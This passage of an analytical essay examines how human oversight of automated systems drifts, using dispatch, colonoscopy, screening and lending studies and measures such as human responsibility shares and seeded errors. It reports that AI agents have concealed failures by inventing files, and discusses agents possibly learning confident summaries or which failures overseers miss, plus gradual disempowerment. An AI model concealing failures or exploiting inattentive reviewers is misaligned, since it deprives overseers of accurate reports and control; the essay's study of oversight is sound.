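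Small losses compound when one person has to meet every condition for oversight. Suppose the dispatcher corrects a bad route only if she knows the relevant fact, sees the fault, has time to change it and wants to. If she has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, she corrects 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, of bad routes. If each chance falls to 70 per cent, she corrects about 24 per cent. Translation could therefore cut her corrections by more than half even if she still meets each condition most of the time.

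### Information

A translator learns to notice what the system can accept. The Dutch patrol officer who wrote the report in his head on the way to an incident was already sorting the incident into the database's categories. A translator also tends to blame bad results on bad inputs, because inputs are what she can correct. Suppose four out of five bad routes at the depot come from a wrong entry. The dispatcher who always looks for one will usually be right, which strengthens the habit. When the planner's lateness penalty causes the fifth, she will probably assume there is a wrong address she hasn't found yet.

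The evidence for this, from observation and interviews, shows that it happens but not how often. There is also good evidence that preparing inputs can instead bring people closer to the facts. The merchants who raised profits by adjusting sales forecasts knew things about their suppliers that the software did not. The dispatcher knows more about her customers' staircases than she did five years ago, but she no longer learns the results, which she used to hear from the drivers. Translation therefore leaves people with less information mainly when it cuts them off from what happens after the system has run.

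### Skill and the endoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI tools that mark suspected growths on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues examined how doctors performed without an AI tool once they had become used to it. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left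 out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the change, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found an adenoma in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

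However, the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same months, after Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and left the centres with more room for other patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

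Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination is weak evidence against the study, because it fell about as steeply as the detection rate, from 0.54 to 0.43, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The other measure is more reassuring, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. If doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones may mostly have been less dangerous.

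Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, call such a change "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects the tool to spot growths may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. The researchers who ran the study replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

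A later trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
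|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. But some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a third study, also describes that study's results as reassuring.

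*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. That study supports the idea that people may search less carefully on their own when a machine often searches for them. It isn't about translation, because the doctors prepared no inputs for the tool.

The dispatcher has gone years rather than three months without planning a route, so research on pilots may be a better guide to her case. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. An overseer needs those abilities. But they also cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. Pupils with calculators still had to decide what to calculate,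 which may be why they did not lose the skill, whereas at the depot the planner makes the equivalent decision.

### Power and motive

Translation can reduce a person's power by using up the time in which she could act. Overriding the system can also become risky, so agreeing with it may feel safer. Allan Tucker, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, describes a specialist who overrules an AI system, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. The Polish counsellors, who had to justify every override, were in a similar position.

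However, losing power can cause translation rather than result from it. The European bank never let its loan officers override a rating, so some of them reran applications with new figures. The Dutch intelligence officers, by contrast, gained influence because managers started listening to their advice. So the second premise's claim about power is too strong.

An operator's motive to check outputs depends on what her employer counts. Suppose the dispatcher's manager counts processed orders, reading a schedule takes as long as repairing two addresses, and one schedule in fifty has a serious fault. In the time she needs to find one such fault, she could repair 100 addresses on average. If she lets the fault through, the driver and the customer have to deal with it.

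*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing targets that discourage people from checking, such as those for output volume, and ensuring that whoever approves a result does not benefit from its approval. These proposals are sensible, but the paper does not measure how such targets affect overseers. The bank data are closer to such a measurement, since reruns clustered where another attempt could earn the officer a fee. But an employer could also pay people for finding errors, so poor motivation comes more from the pay scheme than from translation itself.

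### What can replace an overseer

The third premise, that nothing replaces the lost oversight, is false as a general claim. Airliners now have terrain warnings, UPS drivers can send a faulty route to the experts who maintain the software, and Poland's audit office criticised the profiling system from outside the job centres. The premise is more plausible if it covers only the time before somebody notices the loss and acts on it.

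The drift is harder to notice because the job looks the same. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece on European rules for AI, argues that regulation can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should.

### Does overseeing AI agents degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than its overseers can read them, so they start to approve by habit, do less of the thinking themselves and become less able to judge the next plan.

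They also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Suppose a tired engineer approves a plan because its summary is short and confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success and trains the next version on it, the agent may learn to write more summaries like it. The next engineer would then find it even easier to approve a plan without thinking.

The size of the problem depends on how much more often reviewers approve good plans than bad ones. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 95 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, a gap of 75 points. A tired reviewer approves 98 per cent of good plans and 90 per cent of bad ones, a gap of 8. If a confident tone adds 10 points to a plan's chance of approval, then with the tired reviewer it would help the agent more than proposing a good plan instead of a bad one.

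The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People check less carefully after many approval requests | Anthropic's experiment with planted commands | Measured, in an artificial project |
| Regular use of AI weakens skills that overseers need | Studies of colonoscopy, essay writing and office work | Measured in other tasks, and disputed |
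| Overseeing agents has the same effect | Developers' own accounts and research on older automation | Inference |
| Careless approvals train agents to invite more of them | No direct test | Conjecture |
| Agents conceal failures | Tests in which agents invented files or replaced missing sources | Measured |
| Agents learn which failures an overseer will miss | No direct test | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues say the training loop is possible, but they are less cautious about skill, treating it as settled that "oversight degrades the overseer." One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The study had 54 participants, as Margondai and colleagues note, and a published comment has since documented problems with its analysis and reporting. A survey of 319 office workers found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical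 thinking, but it cannot show which caused which.

People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but not to expect that they won't adapt at all. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. They think this weakens human correction of the models, but it would also limit the damage from careless human approvals, which would have less influence on training.

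### When weaker oversight matters little

Human review may have added little to begin with, as in Michigan, where reviewers let many false findings of fraud through. If a reviewer catches almost no errors, the agency loses little when she stops reviewing, and she might do more good by spending that time correcting the records.

Some reviewers make results worse. For example, merchants at the car parts retailer reduced profits by overriding the software. Margondai and colleagues conclude from experiments that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. The largest review they discuss covers 106 experiments. Results varied widely across the experiments, and most tested simpler systems than today's, so the review's averages may not hold for current AI agents.

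Automated checks can also do better than people. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. In colonoscopy, Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect some of this gain came from doctors searching less carefully on the days without AI. At the Polish centres, the rate was 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived. Afterwards, it was 25.3 per cent with the tool and 22.4 per cent without it.

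Results can also improve while oversight weakens. Suppose a system gets 10 per cent of cases wrong and an alert overseer catches 60 per cent of these errors, leaving 4 uncaught errors per 100 cases. A better system gets only 2 per cent wrong, but its overseer has drifted and catches just 10 per cent of the errors, leaving 1.8 per 100 cases. The people affected are better off, even though the argument's conclusion about oversight is true.

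Margondai and colleagues recommend that people move towards specification, verification and oversight. Specification is input work, so some of the apparent drift may be a sensible change of job, but it is a problem when people never do the verification.

### When the objective is wrong

These objections are strongest when everyone agrees on what a good result is and the system sometimes fails to produce it. A second program can then check the first one's work, often faster and more reliably than a person could. But when the housing formula offers a family of seven a one-room flat, the fault is in the formula itself, so a second program that adds up the points again will confirm the offer.

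Suppose a system makes 100 serious errors, 80 because the program failed to follow its objective and 20 because the objective was wrong. An automated check that catches 95 per cent of the first kind removes 76 errors, leaving 24, of which 20 come from the objective. Another check of the same kind could remove at most 4 more. As optimizers improve, errors in the objective are likely to make up a larger share of those that remain.

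To find these errors, somebody has to compare the result with what people wanted from it. A clerk who sees both the family and the flat could do this without knowing how to calculate the score. Translators are often the first to notice a mismatch because they deal with the cases that do not fit, as the Polish counsellors did with homeless people. If an organisation lets them check results, or at least report what they see, it gets information that recalculating the score would not provide.

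The argument supports keeping a check that does not depend on the system's own objective, but the operator does not have to carry it out. A tenants' association or a court could find the fault in the housing formula, and so could a program with different data, such as one that compares family sizes with floor plans. People can also share the wrong objective, as loan officers do if they judge an application by its effect on their bonus.

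### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much larger claim that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through a long series of ordinary decisions to replace people with AI, even if no AI system deliberately seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, at least roughly. People keep them that way on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and a government that needs its citizens has a reason to treat them tolerably well. If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose out to competitors that do not. Companies that profit from the change can use their money to influence laws and public opinion,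 making it harder for governments to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes might survive formally but mean less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

The local cases support parts of this. Amazon's vendor managers lost influence because of their company's targets, without any AI system trying to take it from them. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that officials use human discretion when they apply the law. The Dutch student grants office lost much of that discretion. They warn that AI systems may keep doing what people ask of them locally while society as a whole moves away from what people want. The housing formula is a small example, since the program follows its instructions exactly.

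*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an intermediate stage in which people working alone would have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Employers might prefer these teams if they were more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well. An engineer who delivers an agent's code without being able to judge it could be part of such a team.

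But the cases do not show that the loss is permanent or that power passes to AI. The Polish government withdrew its program, the Dutch police phased theirs out, and the US aviation regulator now recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying. At Amazon and in the Dutch grants office, power mostly moved to other people, namely executives, lawmakers and system designers, though this may be bad for clerks and students. The cases also come from separate organisations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforcing one another.

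Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the theory for including only the feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička argues that people also organise, protest and change course, so a society is unlikely to slide into disaster without serious conflict. In a small example of such resistance, Poland's audit office and Constitutional Tribunal both found fault with the profiling system. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these institutions still had people with independent information and the power to act on it. An audit office that relied on AI to examine the government's AI might have missed the faults.

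## How the drift can be measured

An organisation that suspects drift has to check whether an operator influences the results strongly through what she enters, but little or not at all by correcting what comes out. Neither is a problem alone, since a merchant whose forecasts drive a stock program may also check the orders, and a clerk who never changes a result may have no say over the inputs either. Job titles, contracts and approval records cannot confirm drift, because they stay the same while the work changes.

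An operator can change many results and make them worse, so her influence is not necessarily corrective. The organisation needs to know how far the inputs and the final results each depend on her, and whether her changes improve the results.

### The human share of an outcome

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure how much the final results depend on a person. It distinguishes *role responsibility*, the duties a person answers for, from *causal responsibility*, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. It calculates causal responsibility from two quantities in information theory.

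*Entropy* is the uncertainty about a result, measured in bits. If a result *z* has probability *p*(*z*), the entropy is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97 per cent of the time has an entropy of 0.19 bits, because we can nearly always guess the result. *Conditional entropy*, written *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty that remains about *Z* once we know *Y*. It is zero if *Y* determines *Z*, and equal to *H*(*Z*), the entropy of *Z*, if knowing *Y* doesn't help us predict *Z*.

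The human share is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Z* is the action finally carried out, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the pieces of information the automation acquired, *Y*ₐ is its analysis and *Y*ₛ is the action it selected. The model assumes that nothing else adds noise, so any uncertainty about *Z* that remains once the automation's variables are known must come from the human. The share runs from 0, when those variables fully determine *Z*, to 1, when *Z* is independent of them.

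### An illustration with overrides

Suppose a program recommends yes or no on benefit claims, half of each, and a reviewer makes the final decision. She overrides the same fraction *q* of both kinds. Half of the final decisions are then yes, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and her share is the uncertainty about whether she will override:

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

| Recommendations overridden | Human share |
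|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 3% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0 |

The formula counts random noise as influence, so a reviewer who ignores the program and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, because nothing in the program can be used to predict her decision. It gives zero to a reviewer who reverses every recommendation, since anyone who knows the recommendation also knows her decision.

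The score also depends on how varied the decisions are. If the program recommended yes in 90 per cent of cases and the reviewer still overrode 3 per cent of the yes recommendations and 3 per cent of the no recommendations, her share would be 0.36 instead of 0.19. Two offices with different mixes of cases therefore can't compare their scores directly.

### Why a translator scores zero

The formula takes the automation's inputs as given. At the depot, those inputs include every address and time window the dispatcher typed. She releases the planner's schedule unchanged, so once we know the inputs and the schedule, we know what the drivers will get. The formula therefore puts her share at zero, even if a different entry would have sent half the vans somewhere else.

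The human share can therefore detect only one half of the pattern, and it misses the influence people have through the inputs. To find that influence, we can measure how much the result *Z* varies between people who enter the same facts *F*. If the program always gives the same output for the same entries and nobody overrides it, a matching measure would be *H*(*Z* | *F*) / *H*(*Z*).

The unemployed woman in Poland had a profile that depended on which of two true answers the counsellor ticked. Suppose counsellors interview a hundred women exactly like her and tick each answer half of the time, putting half of the women in profile II and half in profile III. The facts give no indication of which profile a woman will get, so the counsellors' influence through the form is 1. If they then accept every profile, their share by Douer and Meyer's formula is 0.

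An employer could estimate this influence by having several people enter the same written cases, running each version through the program, and comparing the results. Some of the variation will come from typing mistakes rather than deliberate choices, but the measure is still useful because it shows whether the result a person receives depends on who entered their case.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

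Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. They saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly short ones (intact products) or mostly long ones (defective products). A light showed how an automated system had classified the product, red for defective and green for intact. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact product, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

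The researchers controlled how well the system and the students could identify defective products. The accurate system marked 87 per cent of defective products and 13 per cent of intact ones red, while the less accurate system marked 69 and 31 per cent. The researchers made the task easier for half of the students by reducing the overlap between the two groups of rectangles. Every student made 100 decisions with each system, the first 50 mainly as practice.

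The calculated share assumes that people make the best possible use of the light, while the measured share applies the same formula to what they actually did.

| Students | System | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

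The model was roughly right in three of the four cases. In the fourth, students who were bad at the task overrated themselves and relied too little on a system much better than they were. Their share was almost four times what it should have been, and they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. A high human share can therefore be a sign of bad oversight.

A second experiment gave thirty students the hard version of the task and two systems that were equally good at telling defective products from intact ones but had different priorities. One used the same threshold as before, while the other marked almost every defective product red, along with 65 per cent of the intact ones. The students' measured share rose from 43 per cent with the first system to 85 per cent with the second. This matches the model's prediction that people should rely less on a system whose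 priorities differ from theirs.

The formula for the share assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout the period, but drift is a change in behaviour. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times when a system is changing. A steady fall in the share from one quarter to the next could be a sign of drift, but a new threshold in the software could cause the same fall even if the reviewer works exactly as before. Anyone who tracks the share therefore also needs a record of changes to the software.

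The students also rated their own contribution in a questionnaire. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. But the students seem to have judged their contribution mostly by how good they thought the system was, and less by what they had done. They had also just finished a short session on a simple task with immediate feedback. A dispatcher who hears only about rejected addresses gets much less feedback, so asking her whether she still checks the routes is a weak test.

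### When a share of zero is right

The calculated share falls as the machine gets better. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon system, a person who is less than half as good as the machine at telling targets from other objects should have a share below 20 per cent. A low share can therefore mean the person is using a good system sensibly.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor shows that a container is empty, an operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. Flushing it then wastes milk and detergent worth 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and look, but if the container really is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

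Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator believes there is still milk inside, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2 per cent. In that case, following the alert costs about 11 shekels on average, while checking costs almost 750. The best policy is to follow every alert, so the operator's share is zero.

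The researchers asked five people at the factory about an imagined accident in which an operator had flushed a full container. The operator they interviewed thought the imagined operator had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed. The researchers acknowledge that five opinions are only anecdotal evidence, but the accident also shows a limit of the model. In the story, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a container normally lasts four hours. By the factory's own figures, looking inside is worth the cost once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 per cent, and anyone who knew when the container was filled would have put that chance much higher. The model's share is an average over all alerts, so it can't be used to judge whether following this one was reasonable.

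### Why an override rate misleads

Many organisations already know how often people override a system, so the override rate is an easy measure to use. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, recommends comparing this rate with the machine's measured error rate. According to the framework, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing. The absence of overrides is a sensible warning sign, but the framework's rule is too strict, because the dairy operator could think about every alert and still be right to follow them all.

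An override rate that exactly matches the error rate also proves little. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, half yes and half no, and 30 are wrong. Each of the last three reviewers below overrides 30 recommendations, 15 of each kind.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions at the end | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
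| Overrides at random | 1 | 29 | 58 | 0.19 |
| Is right about half of the overrides | 15 | 15 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Finds every error | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The best and worst reviewers have the same override rate and the same human share. A reviewer who approves everything does better than one who clicks at random.

The override rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to agreement with the system. Polish counsellors changed answers on the form instead of overriding the profile, and Amazon set targets for not overriding the software. A sudden halving of the rate is a good reason to investigate, but the rate alone can't establish the cause.

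### Seeded errors and airport screening

A seeded error tests corrective influence more directly, because whoever planted it knows the right answer. Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did not, somebody inspects the bag further.

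People tend to miss things they hardly ever see, such as real bombs, so the projected images also help keep screeners alert. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how US airport managers must review the scores every month. They give more training to anyone who scores below a target that the government keeps secret.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first examined how many images are needed to score a screener fairly, using *reliability*, the proportion of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups.

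A score that has consequences for an individual should have a reliability of at least 0.8. Reaching that took 159 images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when more than 80 per cent of the screeners had seen too few. More images were needed because the screeners' scores had risen. When nearly everyone catches over 90 per cent of the images, the scores barely distinguish a good screener from a very good one. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them a year.

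The researchers then compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of detecting the item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79 per cent on average, than of the projected ones, so a screener who scores 90 per cent probably misses more than one real weapon in ten.

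Another flaw is that the score records only hits and misses, so a screener who reported every bag would get 100 per cent. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of *signal detection*, in which a person must separate real signs of trouble from harmless ones. A fair seeded test therefore needs clean cases as well as planted errors, and a count of false alarms.

Measuring the drift also requires collecting the results. GAO found that some US airports had failed to send their scores to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO also reported that the airport security agency had judged the pass rates from one of its own covert testing programmes unreliable.

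### Planting errors in the work of AI agents

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI companies to test their human reviewers in a similar way, for example by planting a code change with a hidden back door. They cite the US requirement that clinical laboratories process samples whose results the examiner knows but the laboratory does not. They write that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who follow up warnings from AI monitoring systems. Anthropic's experiment, in which 13.6 per cent of people stopped a planted command, used hired testers on an artificial project.

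They propose planting flaws across everything the agents do, not only in the reviewers' queue, and counting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the people. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50, chosen after more automated filtering. Reviewers who caught every flaw in their queue would get a perfect score on a test of that queue, even though they read only about one flagged record in 2,000.

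Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how much they would catch on a normal day. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, but it does not show why the reviewer missed the errors. Gaube and colleagues say a monitor needs the right information, the ability to notice it and the ability to interpret it. A tester can distinguish between these by planting different errors. If the dispatcher misses a big van in the hospital lane, a problem she has known about for years, she probably did not look. If she misses only the closed bridge, she may have looked carefully but not known about the closure.

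### Recording a judgment first

A reviewer's agreement with a system means little if she saw its answer before forming her own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make an independent judgment first, and that someone audit a sample of the cases where they agreed with the system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also suggests tracking how many decisions have a record of that first judgment and how often it differs from the system's.

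Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 claims and override the program on three. Both record their own answers before seeing the program's. The first reviewer's answers differed from the program's on 30 claims, so she gave up her own view 27 times. The second reviewer's differed only on the three she overrode. Their override rates are the same, but the first reviewer forms independent opinions and then drops most of those that conflict with the program. She may have found the program's answers convincing, or she may be afraid of having to justify an override. If her original answers turn out to have been wrong on most of the 27 claims, she was right to give way.

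The second reviewer is harder to judge. She may agree with the program because it is good, or she may have learned to write down its likely answer. Planted errors can help, because a reviewer who only predicts the program's usual answer will miss them.

### Comparing the person with automatic approval

We can also compare the reviewer's results with what would have happened if the company had released every output unchanged. In the illustration with 1,000 recommendations, automatic approval leaves 30 wrong decisions, so a reviewer is worth having only if she leaves fewer or less harmful ones. The students who were bad at spotting defective products failed this test, even though they made a large share of the decisions.

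To make the comparison, a company has to store the system's original output beside the final one and find out later which was better. Finding out is often difficult because the company uses only one of them. If the dispatcher moves a sofa to a smaller van, nobody learns whether the big one would have got stuck. A company can choose at random which outputs a person reviews, or ask people to judge both versions without knowing where each came from.

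*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep such a history for samples of AI-generated work. They would record whether a person reviewed each item, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found later, how serious they were and how long it took to find them. The sample should be random. If managers send the riskiest work to human reviewers, the reviewed items may have more defects than the others even when the reviewers are good.

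The comparison misses errors that nobody discovers, and a short trial may not include the rare, disastrous error that justifies employing a reviewer. Planted errors are better for testing rare cases like this, since the tester doesn't have to wait for a real one.

### Logs of entries and working time

If the software keeps every version of an entry, reviewers can look for influence through the inputs by checking what the operator had seen just before each change. A change after an error message suggests that she wanted the system to accept the entry, while a change after a result suggests that she wanted a different result. When reruns also cluster just beyond a threshold, as they did for the European bank's loans, many people are probably adjusting entries to get past it.

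A log does not show whether an adjustment was honest, and it misses any adjustment made before the first run. A Polish counsellor who knew how answers were scored could choose the helpful answer straight away and leave no trace. Loan officers who knew that their bank kept every run could have worked out the figures on paper first.

Records of working time are cruder, but they can show that a full check was impossible. An observer can note what a person is doing every few minutes, as Waardenburg did with Dutch patrol officers, or the software can log which screen is open. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the typical review time with the time available for the decision. If reading a route properly takes one minute, the dispatcher can check only two of the depot's thirty routes in two minutes, however careful she is. A longer review time is much weaker evidence that she did check,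 because she could leave a schedule open while she answers the phone.

Response time should also include the time until somebody acts. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged a problem within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Measuring only the time until the review began would leave out most of the delay.

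### Choosing a set of tests

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share | Results that the system's variables fully determine | Influence through inputs, and whether changes are right | Override at random |
| Override rate | Sudden changes in behaviour | Why the person agreed or disagreed | Make harmless overrides to reach a quota |
| Same case entered by several people | Influence through inputs | Whether anyone checks the outputs | Agree on the entries beforehand |
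| Seeded errors | Failure to catch known kinds of error | Kinds that nobody thought to plant | Learn to recognise the plants, or report everything |
| Judgment recorded first | Opinions that the person drops after seeing the output | Whether those opinions were right | Write down what the system will probably say |
| Comparison with automatic approval | Overrides that do more harm than good | Rare disasters and undiscovered errors | Review only the easy cases |
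| Log of changes and reruns | Entries changed to get a particular result | Adjustments made before the first run | Try out figures somewhere else |
| Working time | Too little time for a real check | Careless or uninformed checking | Leave the output open on the screen |

No single test measures both the preparation of inputs and the checking of outputs well, so an organisation needs at least one test for each. It should also choose tests with different weaknesses, so that one can catch what another misses. For example, an operator who overrides outputs at random to raise her human share will do badly in the comparison with automatic approval.

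Suppose the furniture company tries this with its dispatcher (the depot and the results are both invented). The manager starts with van sizes because the planner assigns half of the stops to big vans and half to small ones. In the first year, the dispatcher moved a tenth of the big-van stops to small vans and none the other way, which gives her a share of about 0.24. Now the dispatcher moves none, so her share is zero. The manager checks whether the narrow lanes have since been added to the planner's map, which could explain the change, and finds that they haven't.

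Next he gives the same 200 awkward orders to the dispatcher and to a colleague who sometimes stands in for her. Because they interpret phrases like "after the school run" and "the yard behind the church" differently, 60 of the orders end up on different vans. The log for one month shows that the dispatcher changed 4,000 entries, all after the planner had rejected an order and none after she had looked at a route.

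Over the following months, the manager plants 30 errors in the schedules on the dispatcher's screen, and a colleague restores the real schedule before it reaches the drivers. Fifteen of the errors involve things the dispatcher has known for years, such as the hospital lane, and 15 involve recent reports from drivers, such as the closed bridge. She catches two of the first kind and none of the second. The sample is small compared with the hundreds of images an airport screener sees, and her true catch rate for the second kind could still be as high as about 18 per cent. But a dispatcher who was checking the routes would probably have caught more of the errors.

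The manager then repeats the test with 30 new errors on evenings when someone else repairs the addresses and the dispatcher has a full hour for the schedules. The dispatcher catches 12 of the 15 familiar errors but still none of the recent ones. With enough time she can still recognise a bad route, but to catch the recent errors she also needs to hear what the drivers know.

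## Ways to keep an independent check

The dispatcher at the depot caught more of the planted errors on evenings when someone else repaired the addresses. Having one person prepare the inputs and another check the outputs is an old safeguard, and two studies of bank lending suggest when it works.

### Risk managers and mortgage defaults

Tobias Berg, who also co-wrote the study of loan officers' reruns, studied 76,372 mortgage applications in *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014). A major European bank received them between February 2008 and September 2011. A program used the loan officer's entries to calculate a rating from 1 (best) to 12 and the loan's size as a percentage of the property's value. The officer could approve a safe-looking loan alone, but a riskier one needed a risk manager's approval.

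Loan officers earned more by lending more. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many loans defaulted. They had an informal commitment to accept a certain share of applications, so they could not protect themselves by refusing everyone. They accepted about 80 per cent.

The risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers, but they received documents such as the income statement and the property appraisal. One of them rejected a loan for an old house that clearly needed refurbishing. The application left out the cost of this work, and the applicants' income would not have covered it. The program could not have caught this because it had only the figures the officer had typed in.

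In May 2009 the bank began sending more applications to the risk managers.

| Loan as a share of property value | Ratings needing approval until April 2009 | Ratings needing approval from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 100% | All | All |
| Above 90%, up to 100% | None | 6 to 8 |
| Above 72%, up to 90% | None | 8 |
| 72% or less | None | None |

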